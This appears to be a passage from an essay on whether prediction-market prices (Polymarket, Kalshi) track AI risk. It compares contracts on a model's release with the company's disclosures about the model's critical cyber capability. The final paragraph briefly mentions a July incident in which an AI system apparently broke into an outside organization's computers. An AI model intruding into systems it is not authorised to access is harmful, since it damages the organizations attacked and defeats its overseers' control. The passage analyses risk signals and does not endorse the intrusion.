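There is no known price record, from before and after these events, for a contract on AI incidents or AI regulation. One may have existed among the thousands of small markets on Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold. The only documented comparison comes from the contracts on Astra's release. 商傳媒's *OpenAI新AI模型數週內問世？* (2026), which relays a Yahoo Finance report, gives the July and August prices in this table, and the September price is the one that Hari recorded:

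| Date | Chance of release by the end of September | Risk news |
|---|---|---|
| July | About 78% | OpenAI had not yet slowed the release |
| 19 August | About 72% on Polymarket | On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out critical cyber capability |
| 2 September | 98% to 99% on Kalshi | OpenAI had just said that Astra had reached the critical level |

The evidence doesn't show that the August disclosure caused the drop of six percentage points. 商傳媒 gives no spread, depth or volume, so a few small orders could have caused the change, and it doesn't name the platform behind the July figure. The deadline was also getting closer. If traders in mid-July had thought a release equally likely on each remaining day, a 78% chance would have fallen to about 56% by 19 August simply because nothing had come out. On that assumption, 72% was higher than expected, and traders had become more confident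 of a September release despite the disclosure.

The September price is more revealing because traders ended up almost certain of a release even though OpenAI had raised its assessment of the danger in August and again in early September. Anyone who treated a low release price as a sign of danger would have concluded that the danger had almost disappeared.

Contracts on AI companies' valuations are another possible measure of AI risk, but a limited one. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026, the Polymarket price for the company reaching a valuation of at least $500 billion that year fell from 90% to 76%, then recovered to 83%. The price responded to a threat to Anthropic's business, not to a danger from its models, and an accident at a competitor might have raised the price.

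Thin trading would hide smaller effects anyway. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* runs until the end of 2027 and had a total volume of about $319,000. For its most likely range, a yes share cost 68.3 cents and a no share cost 37.3 cents. Buying no at 37.3 cents is equivalent to selling yes at 62.7, so the spread was 5.6 cents. An accident that changed the true chance of a valuation in that range by three percentage points could easily leave both quotes unchanged.

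A better test would have needed a contract listed before July, for example on whether anyone would confirm by the end of September that an AI system had broken into an outside organization's computers. Before the disclosure, its price would still mostly have reflected outsiders' guesses about how often such break-ins happen, because the people who knew about this one were probably not allowed to trade on it. After the disclosure, the price would have jumped to nearly a dollar, adding no new information. A contract on whether another break-in would follow by the end of the year would have been more useful, because the change in its price would have shown how much traders thought the July attack had revealed about future danger.
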